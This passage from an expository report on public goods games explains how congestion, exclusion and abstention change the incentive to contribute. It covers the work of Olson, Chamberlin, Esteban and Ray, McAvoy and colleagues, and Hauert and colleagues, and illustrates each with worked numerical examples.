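# Congestible and non-congestible public goods: how sharing, abstention and spillover to outsiders change the incentive to contribute

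## Congestion, exclusion and spillover in the public goods game

A public good, such as flood defences or street lighting, benefits everyone in a group, including those who did nothing to pay for it. Each person therefore has a reason to leave the cost to others. If enough people do so, the good is never provided, although all would be better off with it. Economists call this the free rider problem, and a free rider is someone who takes the benefit without contributing.

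Public goods differ in ways that change the temptation to free-ride. A weather forecast is worth as much to each listener in a large city as in a village, so economists call it non-congestible, or non-rival. A fishing ground is congestible, or rival, because each crew gets less as more boats arrive. Goods also differ in whether anyone can exclude people from them, and in how much of a group's benefit spills over to outsiders. These differences matter to someone deciding whether to contribute to a joint project, join it and free-ride, or stay out.

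### The linear public goods game

The standard tool for studying these choices is the public goods game. Each player receives an endowment of money or tokens and decides how much to pay into a common project. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, had their subjects divide tokens between a "private account", which paid one cent per token to its owner alone, and a "group account", whose earnings the whole group shared equally, whoever had paid in. In theory, behaviour depends on the marginal per-capita return (MPCR), which is what one participant gets back from each unit paid into the project, whoever pays it. Isaac and colleagues define it as the individual's gain from one more token in the group account divided by what that token would have earned in the private account.

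In the linear version of the game the MPCR is a constant, α. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, write player i's payoff as

π_i = (z_i − b_i) + α × (b_1 + b_2 + … + b_N)

where z_i is the endowment, b_i the player's own contribution and N the number of players. A dilemma arises when α is below 1 but above 1/N. Whoever pays in one unit gets back only α and so loses 1 − α, whatever the others do. The group as a whole receives N × α for that unit, which is more than it cost.

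Suppose there are five players, a contribution costs 1, and the MPCR is 0.6. Payoffs are net of the endowment, so a player who keeps everything and receives nothing scores 0. If all five contribute, each nets 5 × 0.6 − 1 = 2. If one holds back, that player gets 2.4 and the other four get 1.4. A player who contributes alone gets −0.4. Whatever the others do, a player earns 0.4 more by holding back, so five players who care only about their own earnings contribute nothing and score 0 instead of 2. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, this is a many-person Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player most prefers to be the only one who does not cooperate and least prefers to be the only one who does.

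Work on the evolution of cooperation usually describes the same game with a multiplier, r. The project multiplies all contributions by r and splits the result equally among the n participants, so the MPCR is r/n, and the five players above have r = 3. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) states the condition in terms of r. When r is between 1 and n, not contributing is always the best reply, yet full contribution would give everyone r − 1. Terminology varies between literatures, and *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) uses "marginal per capita return" for r itself.

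Congestion depends on how r changes with n, not on the division by n in this formula. If r stays at 3 while the group grows from five to ten, the MPCR drops from 0.6 to 0.3 and the good is fully congestible. If r doubles along with the group, the MPCR stays at 0.6 and the new members don't reduce anyone's return from a contribution. Isaac and colleagues also gave each subject a 1/N share of the group account, but they were right to call it a pure public good because they raised its total earnings in proportion to group size. To hold the MPCR at 0.30, a token in the group account had to earn 1.2 cents in total for a group of 4 and 30 cents for a group of 100.

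### Four kinds of good

A good is rival when one person's use leaves less of it for others, and excludable when it is feasible to keep people from using it. Combining these two properties gives four kinds of goods.

| | Easy to keep people out | Hard to keep people out |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common-pool resource: a fishery |
| Non-rival | Club good: a theatre performance | Public good: a weather forecast |

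In *Elinor Ostrom and the Bloomington School of Political Economy*, Cole and McGinnis credit Paul Samuelson (1954) with the contrast between private and public goods and James Buchanan (1965) with club goods, which some authors call toll goods. The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom added common-pool resources in 1977. Most economists, Cole and McGinnis note, speak more loosely of "congestible public goods" where the Ostroms would say common-pool resources. Cole and McGinnis also warn against confusing the kind of good with the way it is owned. A fishery is a common-pool resource whether a state, a village or nobody controls the fishing.

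In a fishery, contributing often means taking less. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes giving up resources to make something, as in military service for a common defence, from restraining oneself to avoid a common harm, as in limiting pollution. Both can have the incentives of the public goods game, and a crew that stays in port on the agreed days contributes in the same sense as a taxpayer.

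Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) divides collective goods into "exclusive" and "inclusive" ones, terms that still cause confusion because an exclusive good is not the same as an excludable one. Olson defines a collective good only as one that cannot feasibly be denied to the other members of a group if any member consumes it. An exclusive good is fixed in supply, so members want fewer people to share it. Olson's example is the high price that firms obtain by jointly restricting output, where any sale by one firm is a sale lost to another. The supply of an inclusive good, such as the result of a lobbying campaign, expands with the group, so members welcome more members. The same firms can want both kinds of good, and will then try to shut competitors out of their market while recruiting them to lobby for a tariff.

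Hovi (1986), in *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision*, compares a pie with a lighthouse. If a group cannot exclude any member from sharing the pie, each of n equal members gets 1/n of it, whereas each gets the full benefit of the lighthouse. Later scholars dropped Olson's terms. In the terms of *Type of Goods and Collective Action*, his exclusive goods are common-pool resources and his inclusive goods are public goods. Free riding threatens both, but crowding and overuse threaten only common-pool resources.

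Olson argued that non-participants do more harm to a price cartel than to a lobbying group. One firm outside a cartel can keep expanding its sales at the higher price until the members have nothing left to sell. The cartel therefore needs nearly every firm in the industry, and each firm can demand a large share of the gain for its consent. Olson allowed that a holdout does less damage if its costs rise steeply as it expands. A lobbying group does not need everyone, since a non-member who benefits from the new law takes little or nothing from those who paid for the lobbying.

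### Degrees of congestion

Few goods sit at either end of the scale. Brueckner (1981), in *Congested, Excludable Public Goods*, gives the formula that economists most often use for the cases between:

z = Q × n^(−γ)

In the formula z = Q/n^γ, Q is the amount provided, such as the size of a police force, n is the number of people it serves, and z is the amount each of them effectively enjoys. The exponent γ runs from 0 to 1. At γ = 0 everyone enjoys all of Q, and at γ = 1 the users divide Q among themselves. Brueckner's estimate of γ for fire protection was about 0.25. At that value, doubling the population served by the same fire service cuts each resident's protection by about 16 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if γ were 1.

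The congestibility of real public services is less settled than the formula suggests. *Private Demands for Public Goods* used the spending of cities with more than 10,000 inhabitants and assumed that each city provides what its median citizen wants. Its estimates imply that most local public goods are congestible. Later economists disputed the method behind such findings. Reiter and Weichenrieder (1998), in *Public Goods, Club Goods, and the Measurement of Crowding*, showed that common measures of publicness depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. For instance, if an analyst rates protection by the square of the effective number of police, the exponent doubles even though policing has not changed. The exponent therefore has a definite meaning only when the units are fixed, as they are in a game where costs and benefits are both money.

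The same five players can now serve as a running example. The numbers are invented for illustration and come from no published study. There are five potential participants, a contribution costs 1, and when n people take part, each contribution returns

0.6 × (5/n)^g

to every participant. All payoffs are net of the initial endowment. The congestion exponent g does the work of Brueckner's γ. At g = 1 each contribution yields a total of 3, which the participants divide. At g = 0 each contribution yields 0.6 to everyone, however many they are. In a full group of five the factor 5/n equals 1, so g drops out and five contributors net 2 each in both cases. Smaller groups behave differently, as the table shows for groups in which everyone contributes.

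| Participants | g = 0: return per contribution | g = 0: net payoff | g = 0.5: return per contribution | g = 0.5: net payoff | g = 1: return per contribution | g = 1: net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.67 | 1.68 | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 2.00 |

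The return per contribution (MPCR) stays at 0.6 when the good is undivided (g = 0), so free-riding always gives the higher payoff. When the participants divide the good (g = 1), the MPCR is 0.75 among four, exactly 1 among three and 1.5 between two. In a pair, each player therefore does better by contributing, and there is no dilemma. A contributing newcomer, however, raises everyone's net payoff by 0.6 at g = 0 and leaves it unchanged at g = 1. Both conventions are in regular use. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect* (2015) describes laboratory games in which the benefit of full cooperation rises with group size and others in which it stays constant. It suggests that for most real public goods the benefit rises at first and then levels off as it approaches a limit. No single value of g can reproduce that shape, or represent a golf course that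 is uncrowded up to a certain membership and crowded beyond it.

Suppose next that four people contribute and a fifth joins without contributing. At g = 0, each contributor nets 1.4 both before and after. At g = 1, each falls from 2 to 1.4, and their combined loss of 2.4 equals the free rider's gain. At g = 0.5, the contributors lose about 1.13 between them while the newcomer gains 2.4. Olson foresaw this middle case, arguing that as long as some of the benefit is joint, an entrant can pay dues that fully compensate the old members and still gain.

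### Keeping people out, and what reaches them anyway

Public goods differ in how fast the benefit per user falls as the number of users grows, whom the group can exclude, and what a person who stays out receives. None of these determines the others. For example, a golf club can keep non-members off the course while its neighbours still enjoy the open view.

Excludability depends on circumstances as well as on the good. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2020) explains that the Ostroms treated excludability and rivalry as matters of degree, and that excludability varies with the available technology and institutions. It can also differ from person to person. In Olson's example, a parade is a collective good for people in the tall buildings along the route and a private good for those who can see it only by buying a seat in the stands.

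How much insiders gain from excluding others depends on how congestible the good is. Brueckner introduced a formula that lets consumption differ from person to person, Q = (z_1^θ + … + z_n^θ)^(1/θ), with θ at least 1. When everyone consumes equally, it reduces to the earlier formula with γ = 1/θ. Suppose θ = 2 and a police force of 10 officers serves two houses. The force can give each house the protection of about 7.1 officers, give one house 8 and the other 6, or abandon one house and give the other the full 10. As θ grows without limit, the good becomes non-rival and both houses enjoy the full 10. Abandoning one house then does nothing for the other, so the only reason left to exclude people is to make them contribute.

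Outsiders whom the group fails to exclude congest a rival good as much as members do, so n in the formula has to count all users. Counting only members overstates what members get. In the running example, let three people join and contribute while two stay out. If the good is divided and the group excludes the two, each contributor nets 3 × 1 − 1 = 2. If the two use the good anyway, each contribution returns 0.6 to each of the five users, so each contributor nets 0.8 and each outsider gets 1.8 without contributing. At g = 0, each contributor nets 0.8 whether or not the outsiders are excluded. A town that builds a commuter road has this problem when drivers from the next town use it and add to the traffic.

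Spillover can also harm outsiders. Olson points out that a tariff may be a public good for the industry that sought it but a loss to its customers, and that one country's military spending can be a "public bad" for another.

An outsider is anyone not in the group, and an abstainer is an outsider who could have joined but chose not to. When everybody receives the good in full, abstaining is equivalent to free-riding. Isaac and colleagues ran some of their experiments over several weeks, and when a subject failed to log in for a round, their software placed all of that subject's tokens in the private account, reasoning that not taking part can be read as a decision to free-ride. This interpretation is reasonable in their experiments because the absent subject still received a share of the group account. It fails when abstainers lose some or all of the good, or when they have another source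 of income, such as the fixed side income σ in many models.

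## Theory of fixed groups: when a larger group provides more or less

In a fixed group, such as the citizens of a country, everyone belongs and nobody can leave. Olson claimed in 1965 that in such cases "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". The claim is true of some goods and false of others. Much of the confusion about it comes from failing to distinguish the total amount a group provides, the amount each member contributes, and the gap between the total and the amount that would be best for the members. These can move in different directions as the group grows.

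### Olson's argument and the shrinking share

Olson considers one member deciding how much of a collective good to buy. Let S be the gain to the whole group from each unit and F the fraction of that gain the member receives. The member pays the full cost of each unit and gets back F × S, so the member gains by buying until the next unit costs more than F × S. With n identical members, F is 1/n. If a unit is worth 100 to the group, a member of a group of 10 will pay up to 10 for it, and a member of a group of 100 will pay only up to 1.

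Olson gave two further reasons to expect large groups to provide less. One member, or a few, are less likely to gain enough to bear the whole cost themselves, and the cost of organising rises with the number of people.

The argument about shares works only if S stays the same while n grows, meaning that members divide a fixed benefit. If each member instead gains s from every unit, however many others there are, then S is n × s and F × S is s, which does not depend on group size. Olson noted in a footnote that if a good were so cheap that one person would pay for all of it, and millions then joined at no extra cost, that person would still pay. He thought such cases trivial in practice, because the goods that large groups want usually cost more than any one member would gain from them. He added that the large group would still get far too little, since the ideal amount rises with every new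 member.

Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, accept Olson's logic for goods whose cost rises in proportion to the number of users, but argue that few collective goods are like that. They had to invent an example, in which a university department must put all its computer terminals in a public room and half its members want to work at any one time. A department of 10 then needs 5 terminals, and a department of 100 needs 50. Someone who buys one terminal for $500 gains a tenth of full access in the small department and a hundredth in the large one. The purchase makes sense only if the buyer values full access at more than $5,000 in the small department, or more than $50,000 in the large one. Winning a tax loophole by lobbying, by contrast, may cost the same whether one company benefits or a thousand.

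The running example from the previous section shows both cases. The good is undivided at g = 0 and divided at g = 1.

| Members | g = 0: return to the contributor | g = 0: self-interested members who contribute | g = 0: net payoff if all contribute | g = 1: return to the contributor | g = 1: self-interested members who contribute | g = 1: net payoff if all contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
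| 2 | 0.60 | none | 0.20 | 1.50 | both | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.60 | none | 2.00 | 0.60 | none | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.60 | none | 5.00 | 0.30 | none | 2.00 |

Olson's pattern appears only at g = 1, where a pair provides the good and groups of five and ten do not. At g = 0, self-interested members contribute nothing at any of the three sizes. The group's total loss from not cooperating still grows with its size, from 0.4 for a pair to 10 for five members and 50 for ten.

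### Chamberlin's income and congestion effects

In the linear game people contribute everything or nothing, because each unit returns the same amount as the last. More often people want some of a collective good but value each further unit less. In *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, Chamberlin (1974) analysed that case within Olson's framework. Each member splits a budget between private consumption and the collective good, takes the others' contributions as given, and adjusts when they change. The group reaches equilibrium when no member wants to change their contribution.

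In an invented example, each member has a budget of 12, and satisfaction is the square root of private consumption plus the square root of the collective good enjoyed. A person alone spends 6 on each. Then a second, identical person arrives, and the good is undivided. The newcomer already enjoys 6 units free, is as well off as someone with 18 to spend, and so wants 9 of each, which requires contributing only 3. The first person now receives 3 units free and cuts their contribution from 6 to 4.5. After a few more rounds, each contributes 4, for a total of 8.

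This is the income effect. Contributions by others make a member richer, and the member spends part of the gain on private consumption and part on the collective good. Each therefore cuts back by less than the others give, and the total rises from 6 to 8 even though each gives less than a person alone would. If the two had spent all of the gain on private consumption, each would have cut back by one unit for every unit the other gave, and the total would have stayed at 6. Chamberlin notes that Olson's analysis covers only that case. Chamberlin set aside "superior" goods, for which members would give at least as much as before when others give, judging such behaviour very unlikely.

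The congestion effect works against the income effect. When n members divide the good, a member who pays for one unit enjoys only 1/n of it. This effectively raises the price of consuming one more unit from 1 to n, so members shift towards private consumption. The table shows the outcome for both kinds of good in the example. The ideal total is the amount that would make the members best off if they all contributed equally.

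| Members | Undivided good: total | Undivided: per member | Undivided: ideal total | Divided good: total | Divided: per member | Divided: ideal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 16 | 4.8 | 2.40 | 12 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 50 | 2.3 | 0.46 | 30 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 1.1 | 109 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 60 |

Chamberlin concluded that total provision rises with group size for inclusive (non-congestible) goods and falls for exclusive (congestible) ones, as it does in the example. Olson was right, however, that larger groups fall further short of the ideal amount. For the undivided good, the pair provides half the ideal amount and the group of ten provides a tenth. For the divided good, the fraction falls from 40 per cent to 2 per cent. Contributions per head fall for both goods, so a lower average contribution is not evidence that a larger group provides less in total.

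The rise for undivided goods is modest. In the example, the total never reaches 12, however many people join. A larger group provides less of a divided good only if its members respond to the higher price by cutting their spending a good deal. If satisfaction were the product of private and collective consumption, members would spend just as much on a divided good as on an undivided one, and the totals would be 8, 10 and 10.9 for both.

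Chamberlin also assumed that contributors benefit from giving only through the collective good. *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods* (Cornes and Sandler, 1984) drops that assumption. If contributing also brings the giver a private benefit, free-riding can decrease as the community grows.

### Unequal members, single volunteers and repeated play

People in real groups differ widely in their interests and means, so a larger group is more likely to provide a good that sharing does not diminish. Oliver and Marwell take the case of a university computer centre that could join BITNET, an early academic network, if one user paid the whole fee from a research grant. Suppose one user in a hundred is keen enough and rich enough to do it. The chance that a centre with n users has at least one such person is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 10 per cent for 10 users, 63 per cent for 100 and nearly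 100 per cent for 1,000.

A larger group may even need fewer contributors. Oliver and Marwell imagine users chipping in for a $125 software package. If everybody is willing to give exactly $5, it takes 25 people, whatever the size of the group. If willingness to give varies around $5 with a standard deviation of $1, the 20 most generous people are enough in a group of 100. In a group of 10,000 it takes only 16, because the larger group has more people who are willing to give a lot. This variation also helps groups provide divided goods, but there it has to outweigh the cost, which rises with group size.

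These calculations assume that the willing user pays without waiting to see whether somebody else will. If people do wait, a larger group can be less likely to provide even an undivided good. Suppose someone falls in the water near several bystanders on a dock, a case that Hovi discusses as the Volunteer's Dilemma. One rescuer is enough, and everybody would prefer that someone else jump in. Hovi cites a proof by Andreas Diekmann (1985) that if all players volunteer at random with the same equilibrium probability, the chance that anyone volunteers falls as the group grows. For example, if each bystander values a rescue twice as much as avoiding the jump, they are indifferent between jumping and waiting when the chance that nobody else jumps is one half. The chance of a rescue is then 75 per cent with two bystanders, 58 per cent with five and 54 per cent with ten.

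The effect of group size on an undivided good that one person can provide depends on whether a larger group is more likely to contain someone who will act regardless of what others do. Oliver and Marwell point out that when the power fails, somebody nearly always telephones the company, and larger outages bring more calls. But a phone call takes little effort, and the callers differ in patience. When people are identical and acting is a noticeable burden, the situation is closer to Diekmann's case.

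When a group provides a good repeatedly, self-interested members have a reason to contribute, and the effect of group size can change direction. Wang and Zudenkova (2014), in *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods*, model a group that needs one contribution in every period. Each member can contribute only some of the time, like a programmer who can fix some bugs and not others. Members see whether anyone provided the good, but not who could have. If nobody did, they all withhold contributions for a while as punishment.

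Suppose each member can contribute 30 per cent of the time. A member who shirks triggers the punishment only if none of the others can contribute, which happens 70 per cent of the time in a pair, 24 per cent in a group of five and 4 per cent in a group of ten. Shirking therefore becomes safer as the group grows. Cooperation also becomes more valuable, because someone else is more likely to be able to step in when a member cannot contribute. The chance that at least one other member can do so is 30 per cent in a pair, 76 per cent in a group of five and 96 per cent in a group of ten. Wang and Zudenkova find that, for a range of parameter values, the incentive to cooperate rises with size in small groups and falls with size in large ones. They assume a pure public good, so congestion does not cause the decline.

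### Contests between groups with rising costs

Another objection to Olson's argument applies when each further unit costs more to contribute than the last. Suppose that members of the running example can choose any contribution x, at a cost of x²/2 instead of x. A self-interested member then contributes until the next unit costs as much as it returns, so x equals the MPCR. When the good is undivided, everybody contributes 0.6, and the total is 1.2 for two members, 3 for five and 6 for ten. When the members divide the good, each contributes 1.5 in a pair, 0.6 among five and 0.3 among ten. The total is always 3 because each person's incentive shrinks exactly as fast as the group grows. If the cost rises more steeply, as x³/3, the total for the divided good increases with group size, from 2.4 to 3.9 to 5.5.

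Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, built this idea into a model of groups that compete, as lobbies do for a budget. Each group's chance of winning is its share of the total effort that all the groups put in. What a member of the winning group of N people receives is

w = λP + (1 − λ)M/N

P is the part of the prize that every member enjoys in full, M is the part the members divide, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on P. Esteban and Ray use "public" and "private" only to describe how members of the winning group enjoy the prize. The losers may get nothing even from a fully public prize, so such a prize could be what this report calls a club good.

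Effort a costs a member v(a). Let e be the percentage by which marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of effort, rises when effort rises by 1 per cent. If the cost per unit is constant, as in Olson's argument, e is 0, and if the cost is quadratic, such as a²/2, e is 1. When e is constant, a larger group is more likely to win than a smaller one if the undivided part of the prize makes up more than 1 − e of what each member would receive.

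If e is 0.5, a larger group has the advantage only when more than half of the prize is undivided. If e is above 1, it has the advantage even when members divide the whole prize. If e is exactly 1, groups of all sizes have the same chance of winning a fully divided prize, but the larger group has a better chance if any part is undivided. Esteban and Ray show that the condition holds both when comparing large and small groups in the same contest and when one group grows while the others react.

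In a contest between a group of five and a group of ten, the larger group's chance of winning is as follows.

| How fast marginal cost rises (e) | Prize fully divided | Prize fully undivided |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant cost per unit) | 33% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 56% |
| 1 (quadratic cost) | 50% | 59% |
| 2 | 56% | 61% |

With constant costs and a divided prize, the group of ten is half as likely to win as the group of five, which is what Olson would have expected. The disadvantage disappears as costs rise more steeply.

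How steeply costs rise depends on who contributes. Esteban and Ray argue that each further unit a member gives comes out of something more valuable, because members who give time soon run short of it and members who give money usually cannot borrow without limit. They expect costs to rise steeply for poor people, who give time and have little credit, and less steeply for the rich. They infer that large groups will fight over welfare or job training and small groups over tariffs. They also cite the old advice to divide and conquer, which would be poor strategy if smaller opponents were stronger. These observations are informal and do not test the model.

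A better chance of winning does not make the members of a large group better off. If e is 2 and the two groups compete for a prize of 30 that the winners divide, each member of the group of ten can expect 56 per cent of 3, or about 1.7, before accounting for effort, while each member of the group of five can expect 44 per cent of 6, or about 2.7. Esteban and Ray acknowledge that payoffs per head matter as much as the chance of winning in determining which groups form.

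### Producers who benefit their neighbours

In all these models a contribution reaches every member of the group. But a person who clears a footpath or shares a recipe often benefits only neighbours and friends, and some people have many more of those than others. McAvoy, Allen and Nowak (2019), in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, model this as a network in which each person either produces a good for all their neighbours or produces nothing. Producers get no benefit from their own good. The number of neighbours corresponds to group size.

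McAvoy and colleagues compare three schemes:

- For an **ff-good** (fixed benefit, fixed cost), the producer pays c once and the neighbours divide a total benefit of b. A fixed volume of donated blood is an example.
- For a **pf-good** (proportional benefit, fixed cost), the producer pays c once and every neighbour gets the full b, as with open-source software.
- For a **pp-good** (proportional benefit, proportional cost), every neighbour gets b and the producer pays c for each of them, like a donor who tries to give every patient as much blood as possible.

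If everybody has the same number of neighbours, the schemes differ only in the size of b or c. In an uneven network, they differ by more than that. One example is a star of five people, in which a hub is linked to four others who have no other links, b is 3, c is 1, and everyone produces.

| Scheme | Hub's net payoff | Net payoff of each of the other four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ff-good: neighbours divide the benefit | 11 | −0.25 | 10 |
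| pf-good: full benefit to each neighbour, one fixed cost | 11 | 2 | 19 |
| pp-good: full benefit to each neighbour, a cost for each | 8 | 2 | 16 |

Under the ff scheme, each of the outer four gives the hub a full 3, because the hub is their only neighbour, while the hub divides its own 3 among the four of them. If everyone produces, the group's wealth rises by 10, as in the original five-player game, but the outer four would be better off if nobody produced.

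People in the model copy their neighbours instead of calculating what is best for them, and they are more likely to copy those who earn more. McAvoy and colleagues compare the probability that a single producer eventually takes over a population of non-producers with the probability that a single non-producer takes over a population of producers. Selection favours producers when the first probability is larger. Most of the results hold for weak selection, in which payoffs influence copying only slightly.

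Whether selection favours producers depends on how people copy their neighbours. Suppose everybody has the same number of neighbours. If a randomly chosen person looks at one random neighbour and then either copies that neighbour or carries on as before, selection never favours producers. If the person has to copy some neighbour, selection can favour producers, as long as b is large enough relative to c.

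In uneven networks, producers of all three goods can spread under the optional copying rule. Producers of pp-goods spread only if b exceeds c, and then even the poorest member gains when everyone produces. Producers of ff-goods and pf-goods, however, can spread even when production makes a loss. McAvoy and colleagues show this with a "rich club", a small core whose members are linked to everyone, surrounded by people linked only to the core. With a core of six and a very large periphery, the ratio of b to c must exceed about 23 for producers of pp-goods to spread, while for ff-goods and pf-goods the required ratio approaches zero.

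A large star shows how this can happen with a good that neighbours divide. A lone producer at the edge pays c and earns nothing, so production can start only by luck. The hub may then copy it, also by luck, and a few outer members may copy the hub. Once k outer members produce, the hub collects k × b and pays c. It soon earns more than anyone else, and the rest copy it, even though its high earnings come from its position and producers at the edge lose money. Non-production spreads back less easily. A single non-producer at the edge of a producing star earns far less than the hub, so the hub is unlikely to copy it. For any positive b and c, selection favours producers of an ff-good once the star is large enough.

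McAvoy and colleagues found that producers of ff-goods, whose benefit is divided, can spread in more networks than producers of pp-goods or pf-goods. Dividing the benefit therefore does not make it harder for production to take hold, contrary to what one might expect from Olson. Whether a network can support producers at all depends on how the benefit is distributed, and the cost scheme only changes the required ratio of b to c.

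McAvoy and colleagues also ran the model on a real coauthorship network of 379 scientists, with a copying rule in which people compare themselves with all of their neighbours. Producers of ff-goods spread once b was about 2.6 times c, but at that ratio 75 of the 379 were worse off than if nobody had produced. Everyone gained only when b reached 34 times c. Producers of pf-goods spread once the b/c ratio was about 0.85, and producers of pp-goods once it was about 7.2. The goods and the copying are hypothetical, so the figures do not describe how these scientists behave.

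A tax can protect the people at the edge. Suppose every producer of an ff-good puts a fraction of the benefit into a pool that the whole population shares equally. In a star of 100 people with b twice c, everybody gains from general production once that fraction exceeds about one half. But putting half of the benefit into the pool also doubles the ratio of b to c that producers need to spread.

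## Theory of optional participation when the benefit is divided among those who join

In the models above, everyone belongs to the group and chooses only between contributing and free-riding. Often people can also stay out. In Rousseau's story of the stag hunt (1755), a hunter can help the others, turn up only for the dinner, or hunt a hare alone for a small income that depends on nobody else. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001), in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*, added this third option to the public goods game and found that contributions keep recovering instead of dying out. Their result applies when those who join divide the proceeds among themselves. The outcome is different when the good does not have to be divided or when abstainers benefit too.

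### The optional public goods game

Later work mostly builds on the version in Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*. A random sample of N people from a large population gets the chance to take part in a project. Contributors and free riders accept. Abstainers decline and earn a side income, σ. Each contributor pays 1, the project multiplies the sum by r, and the S people who joined split the result equally. If n of them contributed, the payoffs are:

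- free rider: r × n / S
- contributor: r × n / S − 1
- abstainer: σ

A player who is the only participant earns the side income σ, like an abstainer. Without this rule, a lone contributor would put in 1 and get back r. Because σ lies between 0 and r − 1, staying out is better than joining a group of free riders but worse than joining a group of contributors. Players choose a strategy before they know who else is in the sample, so they cannot join only when the others seem likely to contribute.

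Hauert and colleagues' main example has N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, which matches the running example with a divided good (g = 1), excluded outsiders and a side income of 1. In a group of only contributors, each nets 2, whatever the group's size. But a free rider in a full group earns more than the contributors in it, so free-riding spreads. When everybody free-rides, everybody earns 0, and abstainers do better with their 1. Once most people abstain, two contributors who meet net 2 each, twice the side income, so contributing spreads. The groups then fill up and free riders again earn more than contributors, so each strategy loses to another, as in rock-paper-scissors.

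The puzzling step is the one from abstaining to contributing, because free riders could also take advantage of the newly formed small groups. What stops them is the size of those groups. The return on each unit paid in, r/S, rises from 0.6 among five participants to 1.5 between two. The payoffs in a pair are:

| Own choice | Partner contributes | Partner free-rides |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 2.0 | 0.5 |
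| Free-ride | 1.5 | 0 |
| Abstain | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Whatever the partner does, a player earns 0.5 more by contributing than by free-riding. In a mixed pair, however, the free rider earns 1 more than the contributor. If half of the participants contribute and pairs form at random, contributors average 1.25 and free riders 0.75, although no free rider earns less than their partner. Contributors do better on average because each is in a pair with at least one contributor. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

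### How many people must stay out

The share of abstainers in the population, z, determines how often small groups form. Take a person who has decided to join and is choosing between contributing and free-riding. In a group of S participants, free-riding saves the cost of 1 and gives up a return of r/S, so it gains 1 − r/S. If nobody else joins, the choice makes no difference. Each of the other N − 1 people in the sample abstains with probability z, so the average gain from free-riding is

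F(z) = sum over S from 2 to N of (1 − r/S) × p(S)

where p(S) is the probability that exactly S − 1 of the others join. The probabilities from S = 2 upwards add up to 1 − z^(N−1). The average of 1/S over all group sizes is (1 − z^N) / (N(1 − z)), from which the case S = 1 has to come off again. Putting these together gives

F(z) = 1 + (r − 1) × z^(N−1) − (r/N) × (1 − z^N)/(1 − z)

This formula contains neither σ nor the proportion of participants who contribute. For N = 5 and r = 3, it gives the following values.

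| Share of abstainers | Joins alone | In a pair | In a group of 3 | In a group of 4 | In a group of 5 | Average gain from free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.2% | 3% | 15% | 41% | 41% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 6% | 25% | 38% | 25% | 6% | −0.04 |
| 80% | 41% | 41% | 15% | 3% | 0.2% | −0.20 |

Free-riding stops paying when about 46 per cent of the population abstains.

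There is such a turning point only if r is above 2. The smallest possible project is a pair, in which a contributor gets back r/2 of their own contribution. If r is 2 or less, that return does not exceed the cost, and larger groups return even less, so free-riding is never worse than contributing, however many people abstain. With r = 1.8 and σ = 0.5, two contributors net 0.8 each, which is more than an abstainer gets, but either would do slightly better by free-riding on the other. If r is above 2 and nearly everyone abstains, almost all projects are pairs, and contributing is better than free-riding. When nobody abstains, free-riding earns 1 − r/N more than contributing, which is positive as long as r is below N. The advantage of free-riding must therefore cross zero at some level of abstention in between, and Hauert and colleagues prove that it does so exactly once.

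### The cycle and its long-run payoff

Hauert and colleagues use these payoffs in replicator dynamics to model how the strategies' shares of the population change over time. Each strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. This happens if people occasionally compare themselves with a random other person and, if that person earns more, copy that person's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff.

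If a fraction f of participants contributes, the average participant nets f × (r − 1). Joining therefore beats abstaining, which earns σ, on average when f is above σ/(r − 1), or one half in the example. All three strategies earn the same at one point, where the population has 46 per cent abstainers, 27 per cent contributors and 27 per cent free riders. Under replicator dynamics, the population circles this point in closed loops unless it starts there, and the size of the loop depends on where it started. When r is 2 or less there is no such point, and everyone goes back to abstaining after each brief burst of contributions.

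Over a full loop, each strategy earns σ on average. Without the option to stay out, the population ends up with everyone free-riding and earning 0. With the option, it earns 1, which is also what everyone would earn if the project did not exist. The title of the 2002 paper refers to the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

Raising the return on the project does not help. *The Dynamics of Public Goods* (Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund, 2004) gives formulas for the balance point, and the table applies them to one change in the example at a time.

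| | Abstainers | Contributors | Free riders | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 5, r = 3, σ = 1 | 46% | 27% | 27% | 1.0 |
| r raised to 4 | 20% | 27% | 53% | 1.0 |
| σ raised to 1.5 | 46% | 40% | 13% | 1.5 |
| N raised to 10 | 76% | 12% | 12% | 1.0 |

A more productive project attracts more participants, and it takes more free riders to make joining no better than staying out. With a higher side income, it takes fewer. Inviting more people to each project doesn't change the ratio of contributors to free riders, but more people have to abstain before the groups are small enough for contributing to be worthwhile.

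### How much depends on the way people copy

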